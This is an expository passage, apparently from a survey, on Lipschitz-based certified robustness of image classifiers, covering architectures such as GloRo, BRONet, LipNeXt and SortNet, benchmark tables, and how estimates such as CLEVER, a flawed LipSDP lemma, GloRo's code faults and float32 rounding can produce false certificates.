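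GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, makes certification part of the classification task. It adds an "abstain" class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound. Suppose the two leading scores are 3.0 and 2.5, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5. The abstain class scores about 3.21 and wins, so the prediction has no certificate at this radius. If the leading score were 3.4, it would beat the abstain class and the prediction would be certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes. GloRo estimates the layer norms instead of fixing them at 1, so training can avoid abstentions either by raising margins or by lowering L. (Numerical faults in its reference code can make the certificates false.)

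Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins on all images, so training should not use capacity on images whose margins are already large. Their *logit annealing* loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability given to the true class after offset and temperature, and β is a positive exponent. The factor approaches 0 for images with large margins. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy. A loss that rewards larger margins without limit reached 0.275 and spread the radii more unevenly.

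### Certified accuracy under ℓ2

Published results for CIFAR-10 mostly use ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smallest budget can move a single colour value by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues, and AOL is a 2022 design with almost orthogonal layers:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
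|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

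AOL's ordinary accuracy is ten points lower than BRONet's, but its certified accuracy is higher at the largest radius, so their ranking depends on the radius. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset.

Generated images help more than any of the architectural changes. BRONet gained 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points at the three radii when trained on 4 million extra images generated by a diffusion model. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy. If that meant 5 points per doubling and applied to generated images too, adding 4 million to the 50,000 real ones would have gained about 30 points, far more than BRONet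 gained.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is much lower. At radius 36/255, BRONet certified 37.6% with 86 million parameters, and 40.7% when also trained on 2 million generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% with 2 billion parameters and no generated images, and its ordinary accuracy was 57.0%. A second LipNeXt network, trained for radius 1, certified 22.4% at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. The previous best Lipschitz network had certified 14.2%, but it had only 51 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence that LipNeXt's design is better. In tests on 400 of the classes, also at radius 1, quadrupling LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling its depth from 32 to 128 layers added less than one percentage point.

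### What standard networks cannot represent under ℓ∞

Networks can be built the same way for ℓ∞. A layer is 1-Lipschitz from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞ if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. Networks built this way have performed badly, and Zhang and colleagues explain why using Boolean functions, which take a list of 0s and 1s and return 0 or 1.

Take the logical OR of d inputs, which is 0 if all inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. Any two different lists of 0s and 1s are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest example is robust up to radius ½. A standard 1-Lipschitz network, with constrained weights and an activation applied to each unit separately, can certify at most 1/(2d):

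1. Start at the all-zero input, whose label is 0. Consider the d inputs that have a single 1, whose labels are all 1.
2. Moving from the all-zero input to the one with a 1 in position i changes the input of a first-layer unit by its weight wi. The sizes of these changes, added up over all d moves, come to at most 1, because the absolute weights do. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase the total.
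3. A unit in the next layer combines such units with absolute weights that again add up to at most 1. Its total is therefore at most 1 as well, and the same holds in every later layer.
4. Each of the two class scores thus has a total change of at most 1 over d moves. For at least one move, the two scores together change by at most 2/d.
5. The predicted class has to flip on that move, so the margins before and after it add up to at most 2/d. One of them is at most 1/d, and the certificate for ℓ∞ on both sides divides it by 2.

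For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the limit is a sixth of a brightness level, compared with half the full range for the nearest-example classifier. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for AND, majority, and every other non-constant function that depends only on the number of 1s.

The loss of gradient length cannot be the whole explanation, because the proof allows any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value. The limitation comes from the weighted sums. Each unit divides a total weight of 1 among its inputs, but OR must change from 0 to 1 when any single input does and the others are 0. The maximum of the inputs does this and is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. However, every standard 1-Lipschitz network that approximates this maximum on inputs between 0 and 1 has a worst-case error of at least ½ − 1/(2d), only slightly better than the ½ obtained by always outputting ½.

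Like the objection of Huster and colleagues, this limit applies to networks whose layer product is at most 1, and it need not hold for networks whose true constant is 1. For example, a ReLU network can compute the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1 exactly as ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). This network has a true constant of 1 but a layer product of 4. Zhang and colleagues expect that tighter bounds on the constant could avoid their limit but would make certification slower.

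### Units that measure distance or sort

An ℓ∞-distance unit replaces the weighted sum with ‖x − w‖∞ + b, where w is a learned vector. By the triangle inequality, it is 1-Lipschitz for every w. If b and every entry of w are −1, the unit returns the largest entry of x as long as no entry is below −1, so one unit can compute OR. Two layers can represent every Boolean function, though they may need exponentially many units.

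MaxMin networks can also represent these functions, but only if they are deep, because each layer compares numbers only in pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a four-layer MaxMin network with 784 inputs has a worst-case error of at least 0.49 when computing the maximum of its inputs. Earlier work had used no more than four layers because deeper networks were hard to train.

SortNet combines both ideas. Each unit shifts its inputs by learned amounts, applies an activation, sorts the results in descending order, and takes a weighted sum. The weight of the i-th largest value is fixed at (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. With these weights, training can avoid sorting by randomly keeping each value with probability 1 − ρ, replacing the others with 0, and taking the maximum. If the values are non-negative, the i-th largest is the maximum when it is kept and the i − 1 larger ones are not.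 This has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), so the random maximum equals the weighted sum on average. With ρ = 0 and absolute value as the activation, SortNet reduces to the ℓ∞-distance network.

The certified accuracies under ℓ∞ follow the theory closely:

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin network | 79.0% | 2.0% | not reported | not reported |
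| Best interval-based training of ReLU networks | 98.0% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 98.0% | 93.2% | 54.1% | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 98.1% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 40.4% |

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, SortNet with a small ReLU network on top certified 9.5% at 1/255.

SortNet's results date from 2022, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. For the small CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, several methods now reach similar certified accuracy. COLT, which relies on mixed-integer programming, certified 60.5%, but certifying the test set took about 100,000 seconds, compared with 8 for SortNet. The best certified training method in Han and Kim's 2025 comparison reached 58.3%. ℓ2 networks now do nearly as well when their guarantees are converted to ℓ∞. The largest LipNeXt network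 certifies 55.8% at ℓ2 radius 108/255, which becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255 when divided by √3072 ≈ 55.4. Its ordinary accuracy is 92.7%, against 66.0% for SortNet, although it was also trained on generated images.

Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ does not help at 8/255, because it would require a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest in the table. SortNet's certified accuracy at this budget is 40.4%, higher than the 36.3% of the ℓ∞-trained network that Jiang and colleagues certified in 2024. Adversarially trained networks reach much higher robust accuracy, but it is measured with attacks and not certified. Brau and colleagues report 74% for the best such network under ℓ∞ attacks of the same size.

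### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, depend on attention layers, and these have no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a sequence of lists called tokens. For each token, it computes inner products with all the tokens, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. (Learned matrices first transform the tokens.)

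Two tokens with one number each, t and a, are enough to see the problem. With all learned matrices equal to 1, the weights for the first token are proportional to exp(t·t) and exp(t·a). Let p be the weight on t. The output is pt + (1 − p)a, and its slope in t is

p + p(1 − p)(2t − a)(t − a).

At t = 0 both weights are ½ and the slope is ½ + a²/4, which is 25.5 for a = 10 and about 2,500 for a = 100. A small change in t shifts weight between the two tokens, and this shift moves the average more when the tokens are further apart.

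One substitute, which Brau and colleagues trace to a 2021 paper by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens. A distant token then gets almost no weight, so it has little effect on the average. The resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. The same learned matrix must also be applied to both tokens being compared, although the formula that Brau and colleagues give permits different ones. With different matrices, the slope can again grow without limit. For example, if the first token in each comparison is doubled and the second is not, tokens t and 3t get equal weights, and the slope is ½ + 3t².

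LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity instead. It also replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own spread and can greatly magnify changes when that spread is close to zero. Such designs have mostly been used to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Ordinary attention still has a finite constant on any bounded region. If t and a both lie between −R and R, the slope above is at most 1 + 1.5R², which is 2.5 for R = 1. Pixel values are bounded, so the tokens of an image are too. A bound on one layer's outputs then limits the inputs of the next. So a local certificate is possible in principle, with the radius capped at the distance to the edge of the region, as before. But the bound grows with the square of the token size, and multiplying such bounds over many layers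 can leave a radius too small to be useful.

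## Reported constants that are not upper bounds

A reported Lipschitz constant that is too small makes a robustness certificate false, whereas a loose upper bound only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. If the margin is 1 and the true constant is 10, a reported constant of 5 would certify a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and an adversarial example may lie at a distance between 0.1 and 0.2. Researchers have obtained constants that are too small from sampling, a mistaken lemma, an iteration that converges from below, and rounding.

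### Extrapolating from sampled gradients

Sampled gradient norms bound the constant only from below, however many there are. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues introduced along with their guarantee for ReLU networks, extrapolates from the samples to the unknown maximum:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
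2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. Under this distribution, no value exceeds an end point a, and a value falls below y < a with probability exp(−((a − y)/b)^c).
4. Use the fitted a as the Lipschitz constant, divide the margin by it, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws has a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end point. Weng and colleagues conclude that this family must be the right one because gradient norms are bounded. This does not follow, because if values near the maximum are rare enough, a bounded quantity can also have a limit from the Gumbel family, which has no end point. For a ReLU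 network, the theorem does not strictly apply, because the gradient norm takes only finitely many values.

The fit passed a statistical test for nearly all images. But a good fit to the observed maxima gives little information about steep regions that no sample has reached. If such a region fills a billionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples miss it with probability 99.95%.

Attacks can expose some of the errors, since a valid certificate cannot exceed the size of a successful perturbation. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of a known ℓ2 attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though mostly by small amounts. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, when the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.599 but the attack's average perturbation was only 0.262.

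Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER with exact constants. On their MNIST networks, CLEVER was 37% too low on average, which makes the resulting radius 59% too large. The largest gradient norm from plain random sampling was 42% too low, so CLEVER's extrapolation improved the estimate only slightly. On their synthetic data, CLEVER was 28% too high on average. CLEVER can therefore be too low or too high, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

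### Masked gradients

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a construction on which CLEVER fails. Every input value is rounded up to the next multiple of 1/255 before a fragile network receives it. The network remains about as fragile as before, but the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is also zero.

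A staircase has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and lies outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which give the function a finite but enormous constant. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any of the 512,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image has even one value on a ramp is about 0.2%, so CLEVER almost never detects this constant.

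Gradients can also vanish by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit is so saturated that the computer rounds its slope to zero. The user gets no warning and cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. Goodfellow concludes that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can inspect their own network. It uses raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities. If the network rounds or compresses its input, the designer can treat that step's slope as 1 when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network, reducing images to 3 bits per colour or compressing them as JPEGs. For the runner-up class, the average CLEVER score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with reduced colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression,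 so the masking no longer inflated it.

This handles a staircase function that the designer knows about, a remedy Goodfellow had already allowed for, but the score is still not a bound. Jordan and Dimakis found their 37% error on plain ReLU networks with no added defence.

### A false lemma in LipSDP

LipSDP, the semidefinite method for ℓ2, uses one inequality per hidden unit, qi·(pi − qi) ≥ 0, where pi and qi are the changes in the unit's input and output. In their most precise variant, Fazlyab and colleagues add an inequality for every pair of units:

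(qi − qj) · ((pi − pj) − (qi − qj)) ≥ 0.

The argument for the pair inequality is that all units apply the same activation function, whose slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. That would justify comparing two points on the activation's graph, but the pair inequality compares two changes, which involve four points.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample with two ReLU units. The first unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. Then p1 = 1.5 and p2 = 1, but q1 = 0 and q2 = 1. The first unit's input rises more while its output rises less, and the left-hand side is (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Their version of the expression is twice as large, so it should equal −3. They print −2, but the sign is all that matters.)

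They also found a network for which the bound collapses:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function resembles a cosine near 0, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. The inputs of its two units always change by the same amount, so p1 − p2 = 0 and the pair inequality becomes −(q1 − q2)² ≥ 0. This forces q1 = q2, which would mean the output never changes. The semidefinite program therefore accepts every positive number as an upper bound. The same happens with ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), whose true constant is 1.

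Fazlyab and colleagues found that this variant's results nearly matched a simple lower bound, and took this as a sign of precision. But an invalid method can produce the same agreement, and Splittgerber's exact constants later showed that the variant can fall below the true constant on trained networks too. The method is valid without the pair inequalities. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP in this corrected form, and Wang and colleagues use only the version with one multiplier per unit.

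### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A product of layer norms is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if no factor is underestimated. For ℓ2, each factor is the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix M, which programs have to approximate. The usual method, power iteration, starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and reports ‖Mv‖2/‖v‖2. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The operator norm is the maximum of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the reported value never exceeds the norm and is usually slightly below it.

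Gram iteration, which Delattre and others introduced for this purpose in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the largest singular value each time. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes the square root n times. The Frobenius norm is never below the largest singular value because it also includes the other singular values, whose share shrinks with every squaring.

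For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norm is 2, and the starting vector (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Starting from (0, 1), power iteration would stay at 1 forever. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a direction, but it can lie close enough to delay convergence.

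Using the Frobenius norm without iterating gives a valid upper bound, but it is far too loose. On the networks tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all layers by a factor of 10,000 to 10 billion.

### Three faults in GloRo's code

GloRo, the training method with an "abstain" class, estimates its layer norms by power iteration. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults in GloRo's reference code that lead to false certificates.

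The most damaging error is in the power iteration. After each step, the code rescales v to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are so small that MᵀMv is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, v shrinks at every step, and so does the estimated norm.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel because ReLU(t/2) = ReLU(t)/2, so the true constants stay essentially the same. But the computed constants became so small that GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The error comes from the added 10⁻⁹, not from rounding, so exact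 arithmetic would not have prevented it.

The second fault concerns ties. When the code scores the abstain class, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it also leaves out every class tied with the predicted one. If all scores are equal, no class remains for comparison, and the code certifies the prediction at every radius even though the margin is 0. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input with all scores equal to 0, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

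Only the third fault comes from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computes Lipschitz constants of exactly 0, so it certifies every prediction at every radius.

These failures require unusual weights or inputs. On the networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with GloRo, the code certified 95.76% of MNIST test images, and their own certifier, which uses Gram iteration, certified 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 percentage points. But someone who wants their published network to look robust can choose weights that cause these failures.

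### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. The proof covers the Gram iteration, the product of layer norms and the final comparison of margins. It shows that whenever the program returns "certified" for a list of scores and a radius ε, every input with those scores keeps its predicted class under all ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ε. The program computes with exact fractions. It truncates them during the Gram iteration to keep them short, then adds back a bound on the resulting error.

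The proof takes some standard results as given, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about matrix norms behind Gram iteration. It applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, which has about four times as many inputs. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 95.4% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 36.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at the latter radius without a verified certifier, but the Dafny program cannot handle its architecture.

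### Rounding inside the network

Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, usually in the float32 format, which keeps about seven significant digits. The slack in a Lipschitz certificate does not always absorb the resulting rounding error. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray, one of the verified certifier's authors, found false certificates for all three networks on which the certifier had been tried. These certificates had tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii found no false certificates.

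An adversary who chooses the weights, however, can cause false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so large rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the float32 network classifies differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

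Raising the Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution keeps the constant L of the real-number network and requires a larger margin:

margin > L · ε + E(x) + E(ball).

E(x) bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the input x, and E(ball) bounds it for every input within ε of x. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies to margins in exact arithmetic, while the program computes rounded ones. E(x) bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E(ball) bounds that difference at the perturbed input. The program calculates both terms layer by layer, adding each layer's new rounding errors to the magnified errors from earlier layers. It also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

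The stricter test lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a more precise run of the same network tightened the error terms and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. The method certified nothing in float16. Murray also ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with a proven allowance for rounding, which took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network.

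A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems but not the Python program that applies them. The Dafny certifier's code is verified, but its theorem does not account for rounding in the network's arithmetic.

### Telling an estimate from a bound

One way to check whether a published constant is an upper bound is to consider how more computation would change it. Constants estimated by sampling or power iteration can rise with more samples or iterations, so they are not upper bounds. Gram iteration, branch and bound, and LipMIP's upper limit start too high and decrease, so they still give upper bounds if stopped early. For a robustness radius, the safe value is a lower bound, because a larger constant gives a smaller radius. CLEVER's "estimated lower bound" refers to the radius and is computed from a constant that may be too small, so the radius may be too large.

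A method that works by lowering its estimate does not necessarily give an upper bound, as the faulty LipSDP variant shows. It also needs a proof that its result is never below the true constant, and that proof must cover the version used in the experiments. Good test results cannot replace the proof. SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman, overestimated the constants of Jordan and Dimakis's networks by 120% and 99% on average. Jordan and Dimakis still list it as a heuristic rather than an upper bound, because its greedy search can stop below the true value.

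A reader with access to the network can try to disprove that a reported constant is an upper bound by finding one gradient norm above it or one adversarial example inside the radius it certifies. Failing to find either does not prove that the constant is an upper bound. A certificate can rely on random sampling if it states the probability that it is wrong, which randomized smoothing does and CLEVER does not.

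It also matters which arithmetic the proof covers. Failing to state an allowance for float32 rounding is a minor concern if users trained the network themselves in the ordinary way, since Murray found false certificates only at radii of about a millionth. But if they downloaded the weights, the same omission can hide false certificates at the advertised radius.
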